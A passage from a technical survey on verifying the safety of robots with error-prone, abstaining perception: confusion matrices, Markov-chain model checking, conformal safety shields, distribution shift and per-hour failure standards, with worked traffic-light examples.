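| 5 | 16.4% | 95.4% |
| 6 | 6.1% | 83.4% |

Requiring six cells instead of one cuts false alarms by a factor of 16. The whole guard then has a lower false alarm rate than a single cell and almost the same detection rate. Fränzle and Hein achieve this by using a fact about the world that the original guard left out, without improving the detector.

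The same change is dangerous if the guard requires that there is no obstacle. Suppose the car may drive straight on when fewer than a required number of cells are positive. It then drives at an obstacle in about two in a million cases if the required number is one, but in 16.6% of cases if it is six. Fränzle and Hein point out that such a guard needs the opposite rewriting, and that a guard combining both kinds of condition may need a compromise.

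A designer can use the third value, uncertain, to avoid choosing one number for both purposes. "There is an obstacle" could count as true with six or more positive cells, false with none, and uncertain with one to five. Each answer then has the reliability shown in its own row of the table, but the result is uncertain on 90% of clear roads. If one or two positive cells also count as false, that share falls to 54%, but the car drives at about one obstacle in 1,000.

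For guards in general, Fränzle and Hein propose searching for the best version automatically. Some combinations of cells can't occur in reality, such as a single occupied cell in the example above. If the detector reports one, it has made a mistake, and the designer can choose whether the guard is then true or false. An optimiser chooses these values to make the guard true as often as possible when the action is justified, while keeping the false-true rate of the whole guard below a set limit. A direct version of this search becomes impractical beyond about 20 cells, so they group cells that behave alike. They had not finished implementing the method when they published it.

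The figures in the table depend on errors in different cells being independent, an assumption Fränzle and Hein acknowledge. They expect neighbouring cells to be correlated in practice but leave this to future work, suggesting that the effects will be similar in kind, which may be too optimistic. If a reflection on a wet road makes all 15 cells positive together in 20% of images, the false alarm rate is 20% whether the guard requires one positive cell or six. If the detector finds or misses all six cells of an obstacle together, and reports nothing in the other nine, it misses the obstacle 15% of the time under either rule. For a car that drives on when no cell is positive, the risk of missing the obstacle rises from two in a million to 15%.

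Fränzle and Hein also write that the improvement grows exponentially on a finer grid. This holds only if the additional cells provide independent evidence. Cutting each cell into four doesn't give the camera more information about the road, and a reflection that covered one cell now covers four.

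## Putting perception errors into the model being verified

The safety proofs described so far cover only runs in which every committed answer is correct, and the designer estimates separately how often that happens. A designer can also drop Assumption 1 and put the detector's error rates into the model. The model checker then also examines runs with wrong answers and calculates the probability that the robot breaks its rule.

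### A confusion matrix with a column for "uncertain"

A confusion matrix records how often a detector gives each answer for each true state of the world. If the detector can abstain, the matrix needs a third column. For the invented traffic-light detector, it looks like this:

| Light | true | uncertain | false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| Green | 80% | 17% | 3% |

Each row adds up to 100%. Precision can't replace these rows, because it also depends on how often the light is green. Scarbro and Mangal give another reason to measure each true state separately. A new controller takes the robot into different situations, which changes any average over situations but not what the detector tends to report in a given one.

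Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, set out how to combine such a matrix with a controller:

1. Take a joint state, made up of the robot's state and the true state of its surroundings.
2. For each answer the detector could give, look up the state to which the controller would move the robot.
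3. Add the probability of that answer to the probability of moving to that state.

The result is a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them. Probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM and Storm can calculate the probability that a run of the chain satisfies a temporal logic formula. Badithela and colleagues assume that the surroundings stay the same throughout a run. The traffic light in the crossing example changes, so that example also needs a probability of the light changing.

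### The crossing as a Markov chain

Suppose the robot arrives at a red light. It crosses if the detector answers true, and otherwise waits and looks again. After each look, the light turns green with probability 5%, and it then stays green. The chain has these transitions:

| From | To | Forced to two values | With abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting at red | Crossing on red | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Waiting at red | Waiting at red | 0.9025 | 0.9405 |
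| Waiting at red | Waiting at green | 0.0475 | 0.0495 |
| Waiting at green | Crossing on green | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Waiting at green | Waiting at green | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Let r be the probability that a robot waiting at a red light eventually crosses on red, and let f be the false-true rate. The robot crosses on red at the next look with probability f. Otherwise, the light is still red with probability 0.95, and the robot is back where it started. So:

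r = f + (1 − f) × 0.95 × r

Solving for r gives:

r = f / (1 − 0.95 × (1 − f))

With two values, f is 0.05 and r is 0.05 / 0.0975, or 0.51. With abstention, f is 0.01 and r is 0.01 / 0.0595, or 0.17. Once the light is green, the average number of looks the robot needs is 1 divided by its chance of crossing at each look. This average is 1.05 with two values and 1.25 with abstention.

Abstaining therefore removes two thirds of the risk and adds an average of 0.2 looks. The remaining 17% risk is far too high for a road. The detector would need a false-true rate of about one in 20,000 to reduce it to 0.1%.

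This calculation gives the probability that the robot breaks the rule within the model, while the product of precisions gives only a bound on it. The calculation doesn't count harmless errors, such as mistaking green for red, as violations.

A designer can use the chain to compare controllers before building them. If the robot crosses only after two "true" answers in a row, the chain needs an extra state to record that the robot has just received the first. The chance of crossing on red then falls from 17% to 0.19%, though the robot needs more looks before it crosses once the light is green.

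### Giving "uncertain" its own response

The third column makes no difference to this chain, because the robot waits after both "uncertain" and "false".

Suppose instead that the robot asks a person when it is uncertain, and crosses if the person says the light is green. The person gives the wrong answer 2% of the time. On a red light, the chance of crossing at each look rises from 1% to 1% + 9% × 2%, or 1.18%. On a green light, it rises from 80% to about 97%. For this detector, asking makes the robot slightly less safe, raising the overall chance of crossing on red from 17% to 19%, and reduces the average number of looks after the light turns green from 1.25 to 1.03. The robot also asks about 1.6 questions per crossing, most of them while the light is red.

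### What the chain assumes

The calculation assumes that each answer depends only on the current colour of the light, so it doesn't allow for persistent glare. If half of the wrong "true" answers come from glare that lasts for a whole visit and half are independent, the confusion matrix is the same but the risk is 9.6%, not 17%.

The designer can model glare by making it part of the true state. "Red with glare" and "red without glare" then get separate rows in the matrix, and the chain needs a probability for each kind of visit. This requires labelled images with and without glare.

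The chain also assumes that the light is equally likely to change after every look, however long it has been red. The light stays red for 20 looks on average. If it were always exactly 20, the risk would be 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰) with abstention, and 64% instead of 51% with two values. A counter in the model can represent fixed timing, but it adds states.

*Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (2025) describes a farm robot that treats plants with ultraviolet light and uses machine learning for perception. The researchers modelled one of the robot's hazards as a Markov chain and checked the model in PRISM. Their tool generated a larger model than they expected, and they stress the need to choose the right level of detail.

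### Why finding more pedestrians can break another rule

Badithela and colleagues applied their method to a simulated car approaching a stretch of pavement that holds a pedestrian, another object or nothing. The car must stop just before that stretch if a pedestrian is there, and must not stop otherwise. It can change its speed by only one unit per step.

In one example, the detector recognises a pedestrian 10 times in 15, reports another object 2 times in 15, and reports nothing 3 times in 15. A car that starts at the top speed of 10 has to slow down at every step to stop in time. It slows down for "other object" as well as for "pedestrian", so either answer is enough for the first nine steps, but the tenth answer has to be "pedestrian". The probability of stopping correctly is therefore (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, or about 9%. A calculation based on Assumption 1 would give the probability that all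 ten answers are correct, which is (10/15)¹⁰, or 1.7%, about a fifth of the correct figure.

They then compared detectors with different trade-offs between precision and recall for pedestrians. With higher recall and lower precision, the car was more likely to stop for a pedestrian, but also more likely to stop when there was none. Neither extreme satisfied all the requirements. Starting speed involved a similar trade-off. A car that starts slowly makes more observations, so it has more chances to detect a pedestrian it missed, but also more chances to stop by mistake.

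In *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, a later thesis chapter, Badithela concludes that maximising pedestrian recall might not make a system safer overall. That is true of this specification, which counts both needless stops and failures to stop as violations. But the two aren't equally harmful, and higher recall did make the simulated car more likely to stop for pedestrians. The result supports choosing a detector by its effect on each requirement, but it doesn't support a general case against high recall.

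### Measuring propositions instead of objects

The thesis chapter also changes what the matrix counts. An ordinary confusion matrix scores every object, but a car that stops for a group of pedestrians only needs the proposition "there is a pedestrian" to be correct. *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements* therefore describes a matrix whose rows and columns are sets of true propositions, with a separate matrix for each range of distances.

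The designer has to decide what area each proposition covers. Badithela tested PointPillars, a laser-scanner detector, on 6,019 scans from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. For areas within 10 metres that contained pedestrians and no other objects, the detector got the set of propositions right 72% of the time when each area was a full ring around the car, and 65% of the time when the ring was divided into patches about as wide as a car. The full ring overstates the detector's accuracy, because detecting a pedestrian behind the car counts as a success even if the detector missed one in front.

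The calculation can also run backwards, from a safety requirement to the detector performance needed to meet it. In one example, the car had to stop correctly with a probability of 89% when the crossing was one unit away. This required the detector to recognise at least 96% of pedestrians at that distance.

The probabilities for the real detector were far below the minimum of 1 − 10⁻⁶ that such applications often require. This is partly because the modelled car uses only the current detection at each step. A real car tracks objects from one frame to the next, so missing an object in one frame need not change its plan. Tracking would probably improve the result, but errors that persist over many frames could make it worse.

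### Designing the controller around the error rates

The survey *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) reports a shift in robotics from checking finished controllers to generating controllers from a specification. *Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2022) presents DeepDECS, a method for generating controllers this way when a robot's perception is unreliable.

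DeepDECS runs one or more automatic checks on each answer from a neural network. For example, it can check whether the network's calibrated confidence is above a minimum, or whether the answer would stay the same if the input changed slightly. It then groups the test data by which checks each answer passed and builds a separate confusion matrix for each group.

For a traffic light and a single confidence check, the controller would receive one of four inputs: verified green, unverified green, verified red or unverified red. An unverified answer is like "uncertain" but keeps the network's best guess. A robot could wait after "unverified green" and look again sooner than after "verified red".

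Calinescu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that travels between waypoints and may collide with another moving machine. A network predicts whether a collision is coming, and the robot then goes on or waits. For each possible input, DeepDECS tried probabilities of waiting from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. It kept the controllers that had at least a 75% probability of avoiding collisions, then discarded any controller if another was better on safety or travel time and no worse on the other. The researchers set the safety requirement this low because they assumed that collisions would do little damage.

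They measured how far the best controllers were from the best possible with perfect perception. The distance was 0.20 with no check, 0.14 with the confidence check, and 0.11 with both checks. In a second study, a car monitored its driver's attention and decided when to give an alert. The distance, on a different scale, fell from 300 with no check to 48 with the confidence check and 41 with both. So most of the benefit in that study came from telling the controller which answers had low confidence.

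They also prove that an additional check never makes the best available controller worse, because the controller can ignore the check's result. The proof assumes that the designer knows the error rates exactly. Each check can double the number of groups, which leaves fewer test examples for estimating the error rate in each. A controller tuned to badly estimated rates may do worse in practice.

### Error rates that are themselves uncertain

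Suppose the 1% false-true rate in the crossing example came from 10 errors in 1,000 images of red lights. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. Putting those two values into the chain gives a risk of crossing on red between 9% and 27%, so reporting 17% alone would be misleading.

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, build this uncertainty into the model. They consider a car that brakes when its detector reports an obstacle, and proceed as follows:

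1. Divide the distance to the obstacle into intervals, or bins.
2. For each bin, calculate a confidence interval for the probability that the detector finds the obstacle.
3. Widen this interval, because the detector may do better at one end of the bin than at the other. A curve fitted to all the data gives an estimate of the difference.
4. Have the model checker find the lowest and highest probabilities of a safe run that are consistent with these intervals.

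Wider bins contain more images, so their confidence intervals are narrower, but the detector's performance also varies more within them. The third step allows for that variation.

Cleaveland and colleagues tried this in the driving simulator Carla with the detector YOLO11. They collected 181,000 detection results from 500 drives at a constant speed. They then ran 500 braking tests, each starting 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second. The car crashed in 330 of them, which puts the true crash rate between 62% and 70%.

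When the model treated the measured detection rates as exact, its range for the probability of a safe run did not contain the true value at any bin width tested. With confidence intervals but no widening, the range contained the true value only for narrow bins. With both, it did so at every width tested.

The guarantee assumes that the fitted curve captures at least as much variation within each bin as really exists. The researchers report that this was largely true in their tests and leave the theory to future work. The confidence intervals also treat the 181,000 results as independent, although each drive produced about 360 of them. A few unusual drives could therefore affect the estimates more than the intervals reflect.

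Their detector reports only whether an obstacle is present. With a third value, each row of the matrix would need three intervals, and the checker would have to check every set of three probabilities, one from each interval, that adds up to 100%.

### Allowing only actions that are safe in every possible state

Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, use the detector's uncertainty to restrict what the robot may do. A shield is a program that blocks unsafe actions and leaves the choice among the others to the controller. Theirs works as follows:

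1. Before the robot runs, a model checker considers every true state and every action. It calculates the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within a few steps of taking that action.
2. The shield permits an action in a state if this probability is at most a chosen limit, λ.
3. While the robot runs, conformal prediction turns each image into a set of possible states.
4. The robot may take an action only if the shield permits it in every state in the set.

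At the kerb, if the set contains both "red" and "green", the shield permits waiting and blocks crossing. As before, an action must be acceptable in every remaining case, but the set now comes from a statistical procedure instead of an assumed limit on the sensor's error.

Scarbro and colleagues tested the shield in a simulation of an aircraft following the centre line of a taxiway, with a small wheeled robot in place of the aircraft. They divided the robot's distance from the line into five ranges and its heading into three, which gives 15 states. The robot could go straight or turn left or right, and it failed if it ran off the taxiway or turned too far. A neural network estimated the state from camera images. They collected 5,500 images and used 60% for training, 10% for validation, 15% for calibrating the conformal sets and 15% for testing.

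They used the test images to measure how often each true state produced each set of possible states. These frequencies form a confusion matrix with a column for every set, which extends the three-column matrix to 15 states. They put this matrix into a Markov model and used PRISM to calculate the outcomes of runs of up to 30 steps, with coverage of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.995.

Higher coverage made the robot less likely to fail, but it also produced larger sets, which are less likely to have an action that is safe in all their states. When there is no such action, the robot is stuck and the run ends. At a coverage of 0.95, the robot completed more runs than with an ordinary shield that relied on the network's single best answer. At 0.99 and 0.995, it got stuck so often that it completed fewer. Getting stuck also explains part of the reduction in failures, since a run that has ended can't fail later.

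The robot gets stuck partly because all three actions in the model move it forward and none lets it stop. A robot at a kerb can always wait, so the shield there never runs out of permitted actions. The researchers suggest taking another image, halting or alerting a person when the robot is stuck, but they didn't model these actions.

The results also depend on few images. The test set had about 825, an average of 55 for each of the 15 states, and the model used the measured rates as if they were exact. At a coverage of 0.995, the size of the sets depends on roughly the fourth-largest of about 825 calibration values, so another sample of images could give noticeably different sets.

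### The missing guarantee

The main theorem in the paper applies only to a robot that always knows its true state. If such a robot starts in a safe state and never gets stuck, its probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is at most:

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

With a λ of 0.1 and 30 steps, this is 96%, so the bound is of little use for long runs even with perfect perception.

Scarbro and colleagues wanted two further guarantees for a robot with a camera. The local guarantee would ensure that each permitted action is safe with a probability at least equal to the coverage, assuming perfect perception afterwards. The global guarantee would limit the risk over a whole run. The abstract describes the shield as "resulting in local safety", but the body of the paper leaves both guarantees to future work.

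Conformal prediction requires new images to resemble the calibration images, but the shield changes what the robot sees. Suppose half the calibration images show the robot near the centre line, where every set contains the true state, and half show it near the edge, where 90% do. Coverage is then 95%. If the shielded robot spends 80% of its time near the edge, coverage falls to 92%, although the detector hasn't changed. The researchers propose collecting new calibration data with the shield running, rebuilding the sets and repeating the process, but they haven't shown that this produces the guarantee.

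Scarbro and Mangal proved a guarantee for imperfect perception in 2026, but for a different shield, which uses a confidence interval for every entry in the confusion matrix instead of conformal sets. The shield tracks how probable each state could be, given all the reports and actions so far. It lets the robot take an action only if the probability that the action is permitted in the true state is at least β, even for the least favourable error rates within the intervals.

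In their worked example, the robot is in one of two states, and the probability of the first is between 40% and 60%. The detector then gives a report that is more common in the first state, which raises the range to 54–87%. An action that is safe only in the first state passes if β is 0.5, but not if it is 0.6.

If a permitted action always keeps the robot safe when perception is right, as in their experiments, a run of H steps is safe with probability at least β to the power H. This bound holds with a chosen level of confidence, because the intervals are estimated from data. It still holds when the shield changes which states the robot visits, because the error rates are specific to each true state. But it shrinks quickly, to 36% after 20 steps when β is 0.95. The model also assumes that each report depends only on the current state, so persistent glare can still invalidate the guarantee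 unless the state includes glare.

They compared the two shields on the taxiway task, using simulated perception data from the earlier paper and 200 runs of up to 20 steps for each setting. At the settings with the fewest failures, the results were:

| Shield | Failed | Stuck | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal sets | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| Intervals for error rates | 32% | 46% | 22% |

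The conformal shield avoided more failures, mainly by stopping nearly every run. At the setting where it completed the most runs safely, it completed 25% and failed in most of the rest. A simpler method that tracked the probability of each state without intervals completed 38%.

None of these shields made the robot reliable, because the detector too often left several states possible. In another of their tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart, each report nearly identified the true state, and every shield they could run completed 97% to 99% of runs and never got stuck. The shield with intervals was too slow to run on that task.

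## Checking that the guarantee holds in use and is strong enough

All these error rates come from images collected and labelled before the robot was deployed. A precision of 0.975 or a coverage of 95% applies to the robot only if the images it takes in use resemble those images. If they don't, the robot can fail far more often than the guarantee allows, even if the proof and the arithmetic are correct.

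Conformal prediction needs an exact version of this assumption, called exchangeability, which means that putting the images in a different order does not change the probability of seeing them. Suppose a designer has 99 calibration images and the robot takes one more. If all 100 are exchangeable, the new image is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of how badly the detector scored the right answer. It therefore has a 5% chance of being among the worst five, which is why the coverage is 95%. If the calibration images were taken in daylight and the new one at night, the new image is more likely to be among the worst five, and the 95% no longer follows.

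The error rates in a confusion matrix can still hold if red lights become more or less common, but a designer can't rely on them once red lights start to look different.

### New weather and new places

Taylor and colleagues point out that a given weather condition lasts for minutes or hours and may be rare in the calibration data. A robot in fog therefore isn't sampling at random from all weather. With their clear-day threshold, misses exceeded the budget at night.

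When conditions change, the average of a loss between 0 and 1, such as the fraction of objects missed, can rise by as much as the total variation distance between the old and new conditions. This distance is the largest difference between them in the probability of any event. At a distance of 0.3, a limit of 20% becomes a limit of 50%. Nobody knows this distance in practice, so a designer can't allow for it. Separate thresholds for each kind of weather avoid the problem only if the robot can identify the weather, and the camera-based weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried couldn't identify fog.

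Abstaining would still protect the robot if confidence fell whenever accuracy did. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime images and tested them in other conditions. They measured the expected calibration error, which groups detections by score and averages the gap between the mean score and the share of correct detections in each group. The results for three of the detectors were:

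| Detector | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.202 | 0.244 | 0.284 | 0.237 | 0.256 |
| DETR | 0.438 | 0.531 | 0.548 | 0.539 | 0.579 |

The confidence scores of Faster R-CNN and DETR were unreliable in clear weather and worse in every other condition. YOLO11m's scores were more reliable, but its overall detection accuracy more than halved at night. The calibration error didn't reflect this drop because it is calculated only from the objects a detector reports. When YOLO11m reported a person, it was right 75% of the time in clear daylight and 74% at night, but the share of people it found fell from 55% to 36%. A robot that monitored only the scores would have had no warning that its detector was missing nearly two thirds of the people at night.

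Vision-language models can also stay confident when they are wrong. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) tested whether two small models could identify food from four options, using photographs that were clean or degraded by blur, glare, low light and other faults. In the darkest set, with 15% of the original brightness and added noise, the accuracy of Qwen2-VL-2B fell from 99% to 22%, about the level of guessing. The confidence it stated in words fell by only 0.029, to 0.87. Its internal confidence, the average probability it assigned to the words of its answer, fell by 0.057. A robot that acted whenever stated confidence was above 0.8 would probably have acted on most of these wrong answers.

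Internal confidence separated right from wrong answers well in most of the milder conditions, but did little better than chance in the darkest images. A correction fitted on clean photographs raised the calibration error on those images from 0.65 to 0.76. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before passing the image to the model. This is sensible for darkness, which is easy to measure, but the designer has to anticipate each fault. The test used about 100 artificially degraded photographs of food per condition, so its figures don't transfer to traffic lights or to larger models.

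### A controller that changes what it sees

Abstaining can change the mix of images the robot takes. Suppose half of all crossings are clear and half have glare, and the detector gives a wrong answer on 0.1% of images at clear crossings and 1.9% at crossings with glare. With equal numbers of validation images from each, the measured error rate is 1%. In use, the robot takes one image at each clear crossing but 20 at each crossing with glare, because it keeps abstaining there. Glare then appears in 20 of every 21 images, and the error rate per image rises to about 1.8%, even though the detector and the crossings have not changed.

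Conformal shields have the same difficulty. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* addresses it by fixing the controller and recording all calibration runs with that controller operating the robot. If the designer later changes a threshold or a fallback action, those runs no longer represent what the robot will see, and new ones must be recorded.

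### Inputs crafted to mislead

A validation error rate measures how often a detector is wrong on images that arrive by chance, but an attacker can choose what the robot sees. If the detector is wrong on one image in 1,000, an attacker needs to find only one such image and can then show it every time. An attacker who can query the detector, or a similar one, can also adjust a sticker or printed pattern until "the light is green" scores well above the threshold for True, so the robot treats it as true instead of abstaining.

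Looking again doesn't help against an attacker's sticker, since the sticker is still there. The total variation distance between ordinary images and an attacker's images can be as high as 1, which makes the bound on the loss useless. Calinescu and colleagues' check on whether an answer stays the same under small changes to the image can catch some answers that change easily, but it covers only the changes the designer chose to test. A radio signal from the traffic light would give the attacker a second system to defeat, although the designer would have to secure that too. Without evidence of this kind, the guarantee should explicitly exclude deliberate attacks.

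### Low confidence and high danger

Even a perfectly calibrated confidence score wouldn't measure how dangerous a situation is. Dwedar, Hafez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis*, tested a four-legged robot that shares its camera's view with a small robot car that has no camera. Over 65 seconds of operation, the system used 973 detections of people, chairs and cabinets. The people were 0.91 metres away on average and had the highest mean confidence, 0.87. The cabinets were about as close, at 1.00 metres, and had the lowest, 0.61. A robot that kept farther from low-confidence objects would have stayed farther from the cabinets than from the people.

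The lowest detection confidence at each moment explained 9.1% of the variation in the system's risk score, while the distance to the nearest obstacle explained 36.8%. Higher confidence went with higher risk, the opposite of what a designer might expect, probably because the people were both close and easy to recognise.

These percentages are weak evidence about robots in general. The risk score is the system's own estimate, not a record of harm, and any score that takes distance into account will correlate with distance. The system also made 30 decisions a second, so consecutive data points are nearly identical. The distinction between risk and uncertainty holds regardless of the percentages. A car five metres away is dangerous even when it is clearly visible, and a blurred shape in a distant field may be harmless. A designer therefore has to estimate both the chance that an answer is wrong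 and the harm that would follow.

Another 89 detections (also 9.1%) had no usable confidence score. Dwedar and colleagues treated them as the most uncertain cases, because discarding them would have removed real obstacles from the map. This is a good default for any controller, since a missing score doesn't mean that the detector had zero confidence.

In one scenario, the robot faced a descending staircase. There was no obstacle to detect, even with low confidence, so an obstacle check alone would have approved moving forward at all 361 decision points. A separate rule, that the robot must stay on floor it has identified as walkable, blocked all of those moves.

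### Testing the guarantee in a new environment

Peper and colleagues estimate how well a new environment fits the model that a designer has already verified. Their method works as follows:

1. In the original environment, measure how often the perception system gives each estimate in each true state, and calculate a confidence interval for each rate. The safety proof covers all rates inside these intervals.
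2. In the new environment, record runs together with the true states.
3. For each state, start by treating all possible rates as equally plausible, then update them with the new counts.
4. Calculate the probability that the new rates lie inside the old intervals.
5. Take the median of these probabilities over all states.

A single rate shows how this behaves. Suppose the proof allows a false-true rate between 0.5% and 1.8%, the interval for 10 errors in 1,000 images of red lights. At a new crossing, the designer labels more images of red lights:

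| Errors at the new crossing | Probability that the rate is inside the interval |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 45% |
| 10 in 1,000 | 96% |
| 40 in 1,000 | almost 0% |

The first two rows have the same measured error rate, so a low probability can result from having too little data. It can also mean that the detector does better at the new crossing, because an error rate below 0.5% is also outside the interval.

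Peper and colleagues tested the method on a simulated agent that moves towards a target. They built the model from about 115,000 position estimates and recorded 1,000 runs in each new environment. Four environments with unchanged conditions scored between 0.65 and 0.78, and ten with a large constant error in the estimates scored 0.

The separation is clean, but these cases were easy to separate. The model's guarantee was success in at least 58% of runs, and the agent succeeded in at most 51% of runs in the environments that scored 0. The researchers excluded smaller shifts because they couldn't classify them conclusively. Designers are more likely to need help with those shifts, where the robot still works but less reliably than before.

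The median can also hide a serious problem. It may stay high when the new crossing fits the model in daylight but not in glare, if fewer than half the states involve glare. The lowest score over all states is safer, but it can be very low because the robot seldom visited one state. The method also needs the true state at every step, which a simulator provides but which is hard to obtain on a street.

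Another approach, state-dependent conformal bounds, recalibrates in the new environment and lets the permitted error vary from place to place. The designer divides the possible states into regions, such as ranges of distance from the kerb. The method takes the largest perception error in each region from each recorded run and uses these errors to set a conformal bound for the region. The regions' permitted failure probabilities add up to the limit for the whole run, so the union bound applies. A separate program then calculates every position the robot could reach if perception errors stay within the bounds.

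The researchers simulated a car climbing a hill, using 500 runs to choose the regions, 1,500 to set the error bounds and 2,000 to test them. With seven regions, the errors stayed within the bounds in 95.2% of test runs, against a target of 95%. The range of positions the car could reach was about a fifth smaller than with bounds that varied over time, but took 256 hours to calculate instead of 48.

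The camera images in this test were blurred, unlike those used to train the detector. But the calibration and test runs had the same blur, so the result shows that a designer can get a valid bound for poor images by calibrating on them. It doesn't show that a bound calibrated on clear images would hold for blurred ones. The calibration also has to include runs through every region the robot may enter. The method handles errors in measured quantities such as position, but not classification errors such as labeling a red light green.

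### Dangerous failures per hour

A guarantee can hold in use and still be too weak. ISO 13849-1, an international standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, rates them by the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. Robots that work beside people commonly have to reach its performance level d, which means fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. A precision per answer is in a different unit, and converting it takes two more numbers:

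dangerous failures per hour = answers per hour × P(answer is wrong) × P(harm, given a wrong answer)

In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) did this calculation for a robot arm. Their system predicts where a person's joints will be over the next fraction of a second, puts a sphere around each prediction, and lets the arm move only if it can stop without entering the space the person might occupy. It checks this every 4 milliseconds, or 900,000 times an hour. At least one joint left its sphere in 1.3% of the test predictions. At that rate, about 11,700 predictions would fail every hour.

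Few of these failures would hurt anyone, because the person is usually away from the arm. The researchers replayed the 436 failed predictions from their test at random positions around a simulated arm, 265 billion times in all. Four of these placements led to a contact that the safety check had wrongly ruled out. Multiplying the three numbers gives about 0.18 dangerous failures per million hours. After allowing for sampling error, they report an upper bound of 0.95 per million hours, with 99.999% confidence.

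Yang and colleagues' precision of 0.975 means that up to 2.5% of committed answers are wrong, which is only about twice the 1.3% here. But they give no probability of harm, so the conversion needs an assumption. Suppose one wrong answer in 100 causes a dangerous failure at the crossing:

| Committed answers | Wrong answers per hour | Dangerous failures per hour | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
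| 60 an hour (12 crossings, 5 answers each) | 1.5 | 0.015 | 15,000 |
| One a second | 90 | 0.9 | 900,000 |
| Three propositions, ten times a second | 2,700 | 27 | 27 million |

Even at the lowest rate, the robot would need an error rate of one in 600,000 to meet the limit. Demonstrating that with 95% confidence would take about 1.8 million independent test answers without an error. The one-in-100 figure is a guess, and the calculation also assumes that the precision is the same in use and that each wrong answer is a separate chance of harm. If glare causes the same error in many consecutive images, one danger is counted many times in the lower rows. But at 60 answers an hour, the robot could meet the limit without a better detector only if fewer than one wrong answer in 1.5 million caused harm. This is implausible because the robot steps into traffic when it misreads a light.

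The robot arm's result depends on Thumm and colleagues' assumption that the person is in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes of each hour. The bound is only 5% below the limit, so somewhat more contact could push the bound above it. The test movements came from one person. Replaying them billions of times measures very precisely how often those 436 failures would matter, but it doesn't test other ways of moving.

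The researchers calibrated the spheres on recordings of a different person, aiming to miss one joint position in 10,000, but in the test the system missed 1.6 in 10,000. The change of person may explain the difference. Their monitor for unfamiliar inputs flagged only 2 of the 436 inputs on which predictions failed.

Thumm and colleagues describe their bound as necessary but not sufficient for level d. The standard also requires a suitable control architecture, self-diagnosis, and protection against software faults and single events that disable several parts at once. Their system has only one channel, with no backup hardware.

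### What an assessor should ask to see

A single percentage can't show whether a robot that abstains is safe enough. An assessor should ask the designer for:

- Error rates for each true condition. For a traffic light, these are the shares of true, uncertain and false answers on red and on green, with the number of images behind each. For a guard such as "no car is coming", the rates must include cars that the detector missed completely.
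- The answer rate in each condition. If accuracy drops at night and the answer rate doesn't, abstaining isn't protecting the robot there.
- The longest wait. The designer should state how many looks the robot may take before it has to switch to another fallback, and the risk of a wrong "true" over that many looks.
- A proof for the fallback action. It should cover every state in which a guard can be uncertain, and allow the uncertainty to last forever. If the robot asks a person, the assessor also needs that person's error rate and response time, including when many robots ask at once.
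- Evidence about independence. A designer who multiplies probabilities should show, from complete recorded runs, how often errors occur together. Otherwise the assessor should recalculate the result with the union bound.
- The validation conditions. These include the places, weather, light levels, distances and camera, and the version of the controller that was running. The designer should also show what keeps the robot from operating outside these conditions, and which changes require new data.
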